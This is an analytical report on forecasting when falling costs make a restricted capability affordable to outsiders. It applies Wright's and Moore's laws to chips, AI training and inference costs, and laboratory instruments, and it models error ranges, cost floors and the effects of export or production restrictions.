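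Production figures are even scarcer for DNA synthesis than for sequencing. *On DNA and Transistors* estimates from prices and market size that companies shipped about 1 billion bases of genes and 4.8 billion bases of oligos in 2014. One year's output gives no growth rate, so it isn't enough to fit Wright's law. A forecaster has to use Moore's law instead, even though the rate of price change has already shifted at least twice.

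## Cost declines in computing and AI models

The "cost of AI" can mean the price of computation, the amount of computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, or the price of using an existing model. All three have fallen, but at very different rates. An outsider who has to build a restricted model pays the one-time cost of training it, while one who can rent or download the model pays only for each use.

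The computing bill for training a model is the price of one operation multiplied by the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that improvements in hardware and in algorithms therefore multiply. If the price of an operation falls at a rate μ_h and the number of operations at a rate μ_a, the two rates add:

C(t) = C0·exp(−(μ_h + μ_a)t)

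*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives figures that can be used to check this formula. In 2017, training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000. The computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips was doubling about every two years, a fourfold increase by 2021. Better algorithms were halving the necessary computation every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold over the same four years. Together, these improvements should have cut the cost about 160-fold, to roughly $6, and the actual cost in 2021 was $5.

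### Chips

In the records used to test the two laws, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and that of computer memory by about 36%. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains much of this decline with a simple identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per area of working silicon) × (silicon area per transistor)

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment shrank the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which halved the area of a transistor. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers occasionally switched to larger wafers, the discs on which they make chips. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with each generation. Until the mid-1990s a generation lasted about three years, so the cost fell by about 21% a year. Generations then shortened to two years, and the annual decline rose to almost 30%. Memory prices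 had fallen even faster before 1985, partly because designers found ways to pack circuits more tightly.

Both parts of the identity later became less favourable. The industry expected to move to larger wafers again around 2012 but did not, and the two-year cycle ended in 2014. An earlier version of *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) reported that the gap between generations at Intel was approaching four years. Intel's figures also implied that the area of a transistor had been shrinking by 38% per generation instead of 50%. If processing costs stay constant, a 38% cut in area every four years lowers the cost of a transistor by only 11% a year.

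Flamm finds that price declines have slowed for memory chips, custom chips from contract manufacturers and Intel's processors. Pilz and colleagues, however, cite an estimate by Byrne and colleagues that the price of Intel's processors fell by 42% a year from 2004 to 2013. Flamm argues that studies finding no slowdown at Intel most likely do so because their statistical models leave out important features of the chips.

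Before this slowdown, progress in computing had been accelerating for more than a century. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which start in the nineteenth century. They kept only the data points that set a new record. The doubling time shortened in all six series, and they rejected the hypothesis of a constant exponential rate.

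They could not say what should replace it. One candidate was a curve whose doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. Such a curve reaches infinite performance on a definite date, so the trend would have to break before then. Two exponential trends joined at a break fitted slightly better in five of the six records, but the margin was too small to choose between the two models. The candidate curves almost coincided over the historical data and diverged widely afterwards. The data came from a 2006 collection, so a forecaster who extrapolated the acceleration would have expected prices to fall faster in the years when Flamm finds that they fell more slowly.

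AI developers mostly use graphics processors and similar chips, which have kept improving at a moderate rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate by Rahman that performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, which makes an operation about 23% cheaper each year. The paper instead treats the estimate as a 30% fall in price, which makes its estimates of algorithmic progress about 9% too low. Switching to less precise number formats has brought additional gains, in some cases up to tenfold.

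The price of an AI chip also depends on more than transistors. Memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of component costs by May 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. Servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a very large AI data centre. If the other 40% stayed the same, a 23% fall in the cost of servers would lower the cost of computation by only 14% in the first year. Some of those other costs probably do fall, since newer chips tend to do more work with the same electricity.

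### Computation needed for a fixed capability

Progress in algorithms has been faster, but it is harder to measure. Researchers need a constant level of performance to compare across years, and most tests of AI models become too easy within a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They assumed that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the test's difficulty.

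They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

capability = k·log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with less computation, by a factor of

exp(Δb/k)

Computation and algorithms have improved together, so their effects are as hard to separate as those of experience and time in a factory. To separate them, Ho and colleagues estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the four models in each generation in the same way but at different sizes, so differences within a generation came from computation. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

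The estimate is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall each year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold fall, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. The method also assumes that k is the same for small and large training runs, because there was too little data to test this.

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave a much higher figure in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the cost of matching a capability that someone has already reached. One commenter on the post notes that training computation used to be a good proxy for this cost, but that reasoning models have weakened the link. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of the cost of their performance comes after training.

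Copying a capability can also be cheaper than the training estimates suggest. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because the computation used to train a distilled model does not include the computation spent on the larger one. The exclusion is sensible for measuring improvements in algorithms, but an outsider may be able to distil a restricted capability from a model that someone else paid to train.

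The disagreement greatly affects the estimated crossing date. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today, the threshold is $1 million, and chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Yearly reduction in training cost | Years to the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| None (Ho and colleagues, low end) | 1.3-fold | 17.6 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central) | 7.8-fold | 2.2 |
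| 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, high end) | 65-fold | 1.1 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 78-fold | 1.1 |

Better chips alone would take more than 17 years, so nearly all the uncertainty is about algorithms. The highest rates probably can't last long, because at 78-fold a year the $100 million run would cost about $200 after three years. In 2020, the computation to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That claim, which Mosaic made about its own work, implies a slower decline of a little over threefold a year.

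All these figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. An outsider without experienced engineers may pay much more than the computing bill, or may not succeed at any price.

### The price of using a model

Developers usually charge for models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token prices are a poor guide to the price of a capability because models may use very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a test. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell among the models that offered the best value.

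The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It fell 11.7-fold for competition mathematics and 4.7-fold for software engineering, though the software estimate is based on so few models that it is consistent with no fall at all. Among models with the highest science scores, the cost fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

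Part of this decline reflects competition rather than technology. The owner of a closed model can charge more than the model costs to run, then cut the price when a rival appears. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), so its price should stay closer to cost. For open-weight models, the decline was about 4.6-fold per year in both science and mathematics. After removing the contribution of cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight when it combines four measures of efficiency, but notes that the estimate is much lower than other measures.

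Epoch AI's more recent estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a study that tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests and found an average fall of 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example of a much faster fall than the study's average. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

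The decline has also slowed. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on the study, says that costs fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. A tenfold fall takes about six months at the faster rate and 18 at the slower. On some tests the cost stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the study tracked AI costs only from 2023 and extrapolated to earlier years, and that the computing data it compares them with end in 2001.

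*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports an even faster decline, equivalent to 64-fold a year. On one of its two tests, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, reaching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 0.14 cents with a later open model.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) looks at the whole market instead of the best deals and finds a much slower fall. It compares the posted token prices of hundreds of models with a measure of their capability built from many tests. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability measure gave falls of 29% to 59%.

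Sellers rarely changed the price of an existing model, so an index that follows each model separately fell by only 7% a year. The improvement came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Half of the total decline occurred in February and September 2025, when important models entered the data. From January to July 2026, the price at constant capability did not fall. Scarcity may be one reason, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

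| Source | What became cheaper | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a given test score, among best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Reaching a given test score in the cheapest way | 13-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* | Reaching a given score on coding tasks | 64-fold |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7-fold |

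Looking at the whole market explains only part of the gap. When Zhu followed just the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, its token price still fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. Token use may explain some of the rest, because a newer model that needs fewer tokens lowers the cost of an answer even if the price per token stays the same. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish any decline. But the data on token use came from a single measurement and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, so they are too limited to test the 13-fold figure.

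The tests are another source of error. If test questions leak into later models' training data, those models will score higher without being more capable, and the price of capability will appear to fall too fast. Zhu found possible signs of this in six of the nine tests that could be checked. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the analysis it reduced the yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%. The other studies also rely on public tests and may have the same problem. A model that has memorised the answers to a chemistry exam doesn't enable a criminal to do chemistry, so a crossing date based on test scores may be too early.

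The cheapest option matters more for a restriction than the market average, because people looking for a forbidden capability will choose the cheapest model that works. This favours the approach used by Gundlach and colleagues and by Epoch AI. But neither rate is safe to extend for several years, because the decline varied so much with the level of performance and slowed so quickly.

### When open models catch up

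Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, outsiders need only a computer that can run the model and no longer have to pay for its training. The delay before open models match closed ones is therefore a separate check on a crossing date calculated from training costs.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two 2024 estimates of this delay from Epoch AI, one of a few months to a year and the other of about a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of leading models has become available on consumer hardware within a year. In the example above, the central estimate put the crossing date 2.2 years away. If a comparable open model appeared after one year, outsiders would have the capability more than a year before they could afford to train such a model themselves.

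The delay also fits the estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues find that the capability of leading models rises by 0.55 units a year. With their k of 0.168, a developer who uses the same algorithms but is one year behind should be using about 26 times less computation (exp(0.55/0.168)), and one who is three months behind should be using about 2.3 times less. Both gaps are plausible, but this is a rough check because open developers can distil closed models and companies may delay releasing a model.

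An average delay may not apply to the particular capability a government wants to restrict. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it openly, or decide not to release it. Neither Wright's law nor Moore's law predicts these choices, and one company's release can make a capability available everywhere. Pilz and colleagues stress that a release is irreversible.

### Old capabilities spread while leaders reach new ones

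According to Pilz and colleagues, greater efficiency has two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training and a smaller one spends $10 million. If training costs fall 7.8-fold a year, the smaller company can match the leader's present model in 2.2 years. By then, $1 billion will buy a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

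The leader therefore tends to find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later. The largest developers have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. The computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010, much faster than chips became cheaper. Running the best model has also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of achieving a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as matching older scores became cheaper.

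A new capability can be too expensive for many to use at first, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that this may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. Governments and developers can test the capability and prepare defences in the time between a leader's discovery and its spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leaders' stronger models for this, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

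The leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more now improves accuracy very little. Some dangerous tasks may have a similar ceiling. Once a cheap model can break into a poorly protected computer, its user doesn't need the best model. Monitoring only the largest developers, or only training runs above a legal compute threshold, would then miss much of the risk.

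### What would count as experience

All these studies measure progress against time rather than per doubling of cumulative production. For chips, the obvious measure of production is the number of transistors made, and Wright's law fits that record about as well as Moore's law does. Choosing a measure is harder for AI models because a developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing, whereas a factory has to build every airplane.

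| Possible measure | Experience it might capture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Practice in chip factories | Leaves out algorithms |
| Computation spent | The number and size of experiments | Grows when computation gets cheaper |
| Models trained | Chances to try new designs | Counts a tiny experiment and a huge run equally |
| Queries served | Feedback and income from users | Another query may teach developers nothing |

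The learning rate depends heavily on how experience is measured. Suppose the computation needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, a μ of 1.79. If experience is measured by cumulative computation, and that doubles every six months, Sahal's identity gives a w of 1.29 and a learning rate of 59%. If it is measured by the number of models trained, and that grows by 50% a year, w is 4.4 and the learning rate is 95%. Both versions give the same forecast as long as both measures keep growing at these rates. The forecasts differ once a restriction slows one measure and not the other. A shortage of chips, for example, would reduce the computation used but might lead researchers to train more small experimental models.

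Computation used is probably the best of the four measures for algorithms, because developers need computation to test ideas. But progress can also increase the computation used, just as falling costs increased production in DNA sequencing, so a good fit would not show that computation caused the progress. Spillovers complicate the measure further, because a small developer can read published research or download a rival's model and so benefit from experiments that others paid for.

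The records are too short to choose between the laws. Epoch AI's covers about three years, and three yearly changes are too few for the error formula to give a finite value. Quarterly or monthly data add less information than the number of data points suggests, because a few model releases cause most of the change. When Zhu started the record one month later, the yearly decline came out at 35% instead of 40%. When the study added one month at the end, from a different data source, the decline came out at 52%.

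Even a clear change in how fast costs fall would have more than one possible explanation. The slowdown in Epoch AI's data could mean that production grew more slowly, as Wright's law would suggest, or that developers make the easiest savings soon after a capability appears. Growth in frontier capability, by contrast, seems to have sped up. Ho and colleagues find that it nearly doubled after April 2024, though their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated records that contained none. To tell the laws apart, researchers would need to observe costs through a long interruption in the growth of computation and know how much computation developers used for experiments.

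## Turning a cost curve into a date with an error range

To find the crossing date, a forecaster sets the cost in either law equal to the threshold cost, C*, and solves for time. Under Moore's law, the crossing is T years away, where

C* = C0·exp(−μT)

T = log(C0/C*)/μ

Under Wright's law, if Z* is the cumulative production at which the cost reaches the threshold, then

Z*/Z0 = (C0/C*)^(1/w)

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, it will reach Z* in log(Z*/Z0)/r years.

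Suppose a laboratory instrument costs $500,000, the threshold is $50,000, and the instrument follows the same trends as solar modules, with a μ of 0.121, an r of 0.318 and a w of 0.38. The cost has to fall tenfold, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303. Under Moore's law, the cost reaches the threshold in 2.303/0.121, or 19.0, years. Under Wright's law, cumulative production must first grow to 10^(1/0.38), or about 428, times today's level. The natural logarithm of 428 is 6.06, so at unchanged growth this takes 6.06/0.318, or 19.1, years.

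The multiple is a useful check on the date. If 2,000 instruments exist today, Wright's law requires about 856,000 before the crossing. If only a few thousand laboratories could ever want one, production will slow long before that, and a forecaster who used only Moore's law might not notice the problem. Under Wright's law, the crossing is 38 years away at half the growth rate, and more than 1,500 years away if yearly output stays at its present level.

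Lafond and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could take future production from expert forecasts or from a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as the market fills. Smaller errors in the production forecast change the date less. If r is 0.05 higher or lower than expected, the date moves by about three years.

### From an error in cost to an error in years

The error formula from the hindcasts gives an expected squared error of K²(τ + τ²/m) in the logarithm of cost for a forecast τ years ahead from m past yearly changes. K is 0.153 for solar modules. The logarithm of cost falls by μ each year, so dividing the error in the logarithm by μ converts it into years.

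| Yearly changes in the record | Cost error at 19 years (one standard deviation) | Equivalent error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Factor of 2.2 | 6.7 years |
| 5 | Factor of 4.3 | 12 years |

These errors in years are only approximate, because they are symmetric and the real range is lopsided. The crossing is more likely to come 12 years late than 12 years early. If costs fall more slowly than expected, the crossing comes later, which leaves more years for further shocks and for the error in μ to build up.

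A forecaster also has to decide which event to date. Farmer and Lafond show how to calculate the chance that a cost will be below a given level on a particular date, but for many restrictions it matters more whether the cost has *ever* been below that level. If the price of the instrument falls below $50,000 for a few months, a criminal group can buy one and keep it after the price rises again. In the example, the cost has a 50% chance of being below the threshold at 19.0 years, but a 56% chance of having been below it at some point by then.

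### The first crossing

The first hitting time of a fluctuating quantity is the moment it first reaches a boundary. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews uses of this concept, such as modelling the length of hospital stays and the survival of new businesses. In a model of strikes, the quantity is the distance between the positions of management and workers, and the strike ends when that distance reaches zero. For a restriction, the corresponding distance is log(C0/C*), the amount by which the logarithm of cost still has to fall.

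If this distance shrinks at a known average rate and random shocks push it up and down, the time until the first crossing follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the late side. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025), which applies the same model to patients' health, gives the distribution's two parameters. In the notation used for costs, they are

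mean = log(C0/C*)/μ

shape = (log(C0/C*)/K)²

The variance of an inverse Gaussian distribution is the mean cubed, divided by the shape parameter. The standard deviation here simplifies to K·√T/μ, where T is the mean. In the example, the mean is 19.0 years and the standard deviation is 0.153 × √19.0/0.121, or about 5.5 years.

This 5.5 years reflects only future shocks. A forecaster also has to estimate μ, and the error in that estimate spreads the dates further. The table gives how many years it takes for the chance of a first crossing to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming K is known.

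| What the forecaster knows about μ | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 12.7 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| An estimate from 40 yearly changes | 12.1 | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| An estimate from 5 yearly changes | 9.8 | 18.3 | 66 |

A short record makes the late dates much later but the early ones only about three years earlier. Even poor data can therefore help someone who mainly wants to know how soon the crossing could come. With only five changes, there is about a 3% chance that the crossing never happens, because the true trend might be flat or upward.

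A cost that rises on average can still fall to the threshold by chance. Lee and Whitmore give a formula for the probability that a quantity drifting away from a boundary ever reaches it. If the instrument's cost rose by an average of 1% a year with the same volatility, it would still have a 14% chance of ever falling tenfold.

The table treats yearly shocks as independent. Farmer and Lafond chose a correlation between shocks to match their hindcasts. Using that correlation with a record of 40 yearly changes raises the cost error at 19 years from a factor of 2.2 to about 3.0, and moves the date with a 10% chance of a crossing from about 12 years away to about 10.

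### Why a cautious planner uses an early date

A planner who has defences ready by the median date has a 50% chance of being too late. That is acceptable only if being late does no more harm than being early. For a dangerous capability, being late usually does more harm because it leaves people exposed, whereas being early means spending money to maintain defences before they are needed.

The right date depends on the ratio of these two harms. Suppose each year of being late is nine times as harmful as each year of being early. Postponing the deadline by a day saves one unit of harm if the capability has not yet arrived and adds nine if it has. If p is the chance that it has arrived, postponing is worthwhile as long as

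9p < 1 − p

which means as long as p is below 10%. The planner should therefore have the defences ready by the date with a 10% chance of a crossing, which is 12 years away in the example with 40 yearly changes. If the defences take five years to build, work has to start within seven years, even though the median crossing is 18 years away. More generally, if being late is a times as harmful as being early, the planner should choose the date at which the chance of a crossing reaches 1/(1 + a).

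An early date calculated this way allows for ordinary variation in how fast costs fall, but not for a change of method. After DNA sequencing centres changed their method, the cost of a human genome fell to $7,743 in four years. A forecast from the earlier trend would have given only a 10% chance of reaching that cost within about 12 years.

One way to allow for new methods is to treat each as a separate route to the threshold. The crossing date is then the earliest date on which any route becomes affordable. Lee and Whitmore describe a similar approach in medicine, where several diseases progress in the same patient and the first to reach a fatal level determines the date of death. If the instrument had two independent routes, each with a known trend and the same forecast, the median would fall from 18.3 years to 15.6. But it is hard to estimate a date for a method that nobody has tried yet.

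### What a unit price leaves out

Forecasters can use any cost in the formulas, and the easiest figure to find is usually a market price. An outsider who has to make the product instead of buying it faces other costs.

A manufacturer spreads its fixed costs over all the units it sells. If a factory costs $100 million and makes a million units, each unit has to cover only $100 of that. An outsider who has to build the same factory to make one unit pays the full $100 million. A cheap product may therefore be far too expensive for someone who cannot buy it and has to make it, unless a small workshop can make it by another method.

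Skilled labour is another cost that may not fall with the price of equipment. Experienced engineers' pay does not fall by 11% each year, and it may rise. A market price includes the time of a manufacturer's practised staff, but a newcomer's staff will usually take longer to do the same work.

Outsiders may also need several attempts. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, they need four on average, and a budget for eight gives about a 90% chance of at least one success. If every attempt uses up a full set of equipment, paying for four attempts instead of one delays the crossing by ln(4)/0.121, or about 11 years. The delay is much shorter if they can reuse the equipment.

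The average number of attempts can mislead, though, when many groups are trying. If 20 groups can each afford one independent attempt with a 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. A restriction meant to stop every group should therefore be based on the cost of a single attempt, while one aimed at a particular group can reasonably include the cost of the failed attempts expected before a success.

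### When a floor cost prevents the crossing

Some of these expenses form a floor cost, F, that does not fall. If V0 is the part of today's cost that does fall, the total under Moore's law is

C(t) = F + V0·exp(−μt)

and the crossing date becomes

T = log(V0/(C* − F))/μ

Under Wright's law, the required production multiple is (V0/(C* − F))^(1/w). Neither formula has a solution if the floor cost is at or above the threshold. The table sets today's total cost at 100 and the threshold at 10, and applies the earlier example's trends to the part of the cost that falls.

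| Floor cost | Years to the crossing | Cumulative production needed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 428 |
| 5 | 24 | 2,300 |
| 9 | 37 | 143,000 |
| 10 or more | Never | No amount is enough |

A floor of 9% of today's cost therefore nearly doubles the wait, and a floor of 10% makes it endless. A forecaster is unlikely to be able to tell from past costs which floor applies. With a floor of 10, the total cost after ten years would be 37 instead of 30, and that gap is less than half the size of the typical accumulated shocks, so the forecaster has to look for the floor in the list of inputs.

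If the part of the cost that does not fall is labour, the total can start rising again. Suppose skilled work makes up 8 of today's total of 100. If wages stay flat, the total reaches the threshold in about 32 years. If wages rise by 2% a year, the total never falls below about 17, so it never reaches the threshold.

Fuel sets a floor of this kind on the cost of coal-fired electricity. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the total cost. If the price of coal and the efficiency of plants stay the same, the total cannot fall below 40% of today's level, even if the plants themselves become free. Doubling their efficiency would lower the floor to 20%, which still rules out a tenfold fall.

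Lithium-ion batteries show the risk of trusting a predicted price floor too much. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the electric-car revolution may take a lot longer than expected*, many people saw $100 per kilowatt-hour as the price at which electric cars would match petrol cars without subsidies. Conventional learning curves predicted a price below $100 by 2030. *Learning only buys you so much* (Hsieh, Pan and colleagues, 2019) called this unrealistic because the curves left out the cost of essential materials. It predicted that the price of batteries based on nickel, manganese and cobalt would fall only to about $124 by 2030.

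By the end of 2025, the average battery pack already cost $108 per kilowatt-hour, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Packs for stationary storage cost $70, according to ESS News' *BNEF*, an article on the same survey. Metal prices rose that year, but manufacturers were switching to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper battery chemistry that needs no nickel or cobalt. The predicted floor applied to one set of ingredients, which manufacturers could change. BloombergNEF also credits overcapacity and intense competition, so some of the fall may reflect thinner profits rather than lower costs.

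A more detailed model can allow for some of this. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) gives each battery material a price floor that moves with the prices of its minerals, and applies Wright's law to the rest of the material's price. It then multiplies the price by the amount of material needed per kilowatt-hour, which falls as engineers improve the cells. The floor per kilowatt-hour can therefore drop even if the floor per kilogram stays the same.

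*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes simpler options. A forecaster can give each component its own learning rate, set a cost floor for the whole product, or reduce the learning rate as production grows. The last option may add errors because nobody knows how fast to reduce the rate. For a restricted capability, separate learning rates for each component are usually the best choice because they show which input would have to change for the floor to disappear.

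### When the threshold itself is uncertain

Governments seldom know exactly what the people they are trying to stop can afford. Suppose the best estimate of C* is still $50,000, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that. If a factor of two is one standard deviation, this uncertainty adds an error of log 2/0.121, or 5.7 years, to the date. That is about as much as all the future shocks to the instrument's cost add.

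If the two errors are independent, their variances add. With a known trend, the standard deviation of the crossing date rises from 5.5 years to √(5.5² + 5.7²), or about 8 years. The date by which there is a 10% chance of a crossing moves from 12.7 years away to 9.5, and the date for a 90% chance moves from 26.4 to about 30. The crossing date now follows a mixture of inverse Gaussian distributions, one for each possible threshold, instead of a single one. *On competing risk and degradation processes* derives such a mixture for items that fail when accumulated wear reaches an unknown limit.

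The threshold can also change over time. Farmer and Lafond considered solar modules competing with a technology that costs a third as much and whose cost fluctuates without a trend, so that the rival's cost is the threshold. Making that cost more volatile left the median crossing about 11 years away but increased the chance of a much earlier or later one. A trend in the threshold does move the median. If the budgets of the groups that a restriction targets grow by 5% a year after inflation, they can afford the $500,000 instrument in less than 14 years instead of 19.

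How much effort to spend on estimating the threshold depends on how fast the cost is falling. A twofold error in the threshold moves the crossing date by about 34 years if the cost falls 2% a year. If the cost falls 7.8-fold a year, as in the central estimate for training an AI model, the same error moves the date by four months.

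## How a restriction changes the cost curve

The 19-year forecast for the laboratory instrument assumes that production keeps growing as before. A restriction that slows production leaves the Moore's law date where it is and pushes back the Wright's law date. If costs respond to both time and experience, the crossing is T years away, where

log(C0/C*) = h·T + w·log(Z(T)/Z0)

Here h is the exogenous trend and Z(T) is cumulative production at the crossing. Time is the only cause if w is zero, and experience is the only cause if h is zero. Wartime records suggest a roughly equal split on average. If the split is exactly equal, each cause supplies half of the past yearly fall of 0.121, so h is 0.0605 and w is 0.19.

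| Production after the restriction | Time only | Experience only | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 19 years | 19 years | 19 years |
| Cumulative production grows half as fast | 19 years | 38 years | 25 years |
| Yearly output stays at its present level | 19 years | More than 1,500 years | 31 years |
| Production stops | 19 years | Never | 38 years |

When growth halves, the equal split gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.0605 + 0.19 × 0.159, or about 0.091. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost, which is 2.303 in natural logs, takes about 25 years. Experience now accounts for only a third of the yearly fall, because the split is equal only at the old rate of growth.

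These dates rest on several assumptions. The restriction starts today, takes full effect at once, lasts until the crossing and does not affect the exogenous trend. Every unit adds to a single worldwide stock of experience, no experience is lost, and the cost has no floor. If the restriction instead halves growth only after ten years, the experience-only date is 28 years away rather than 38, because the cost has already covered half the distance (in logarithms) at the old speed.

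The figure of more than 1,500 years reflects the model's limits and should not be used as a date. It is the time a constant yearly output would take to multiply the cumulative total by 428, and a record of about 40 years cannot support so long an extrapolation. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that experience caused all of the past fall in cost. If just a twelfth of the fall came from time instead, the crossing would be about 110 years away, and no cost record could rule out so small an exogenous trend. A forecaster can conclude little more from an answer in the thousands of years than that the restriction could matter a great deal if experience were the only cause.

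### Whose production counts

The table treats a restriction as a change in world output, but many restrictions barely change it. Suppose a government bans exports of the instrument to buyers who account for 5% of sales, while hospitals and universities elsewhere keep buying. Cumulative production can never fall more than 5% below its old path, so even if experience is the only cause of progress, the world price reaches the threshold at most two months late. If the banned buyers had accounted for 30% of sales, the delay would be little more than a year.

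A ban on sales to particular buyers works by raising the price they pay above the world price. If they have to pay a smuggler double, they can afford the capability almost six years later than ordinary customers. But the smuggler's price still falls as fast as the market price, because the civilian industry keeps gaining experience.

A limit on production does slow the fall in cost, provided it covers the whole world. Suppose governments freeze yearly output in countries that account for nine-tenths of production, while the other tenth keeps growing at its old rate. If experience alone lowers cost and all producers share it, the crossing comes after 26 years, compared with more than 1,500 under a worldwide freeze. The uncovered tenth needs only about seven extra years to grow to the size of the whole industry. A limit with a small gap therefore delays the crossing by years, and the gap's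 current size matters less than how fast production inside it can grow.

When a product has only a few makers, governments can more easily find and stop them all, but it also takes fewer units to double cumulative production and so lower the cost under Wright's law. If the world has made 40 units, one secret workshop could double that total by making 40 more. The forecast then depends on a handful of organisations, and on what happens to their staff and equipment after the ban.

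A limit on publishing methods leaves production alone and tries to stop outsiders from learning what producers have learned. To represent it, a forecaster has to give the outsider its own stock of experience:

experience = own output + λ × everyone else's output

Both outputs are cumulative, and λ measures the spillover. At λ = 1 all producers share one pool of experience, as in the table, and at λ = 0 each learns only from its own output. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuller version of this formula for chip factories, adding a weight for what a factory learns from making other kinds of chip.

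### How far experience travels

The best-known estimate of λ comes from memory chips. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992, using each firm's quarterly shipments. Costs fell by about 20% per doubling of experience, and a firm learned three times as much from making a unit itself as from a unit made by another firm, so λ was about a third. Spillovers were as strong between firms in different countries as within the same country.

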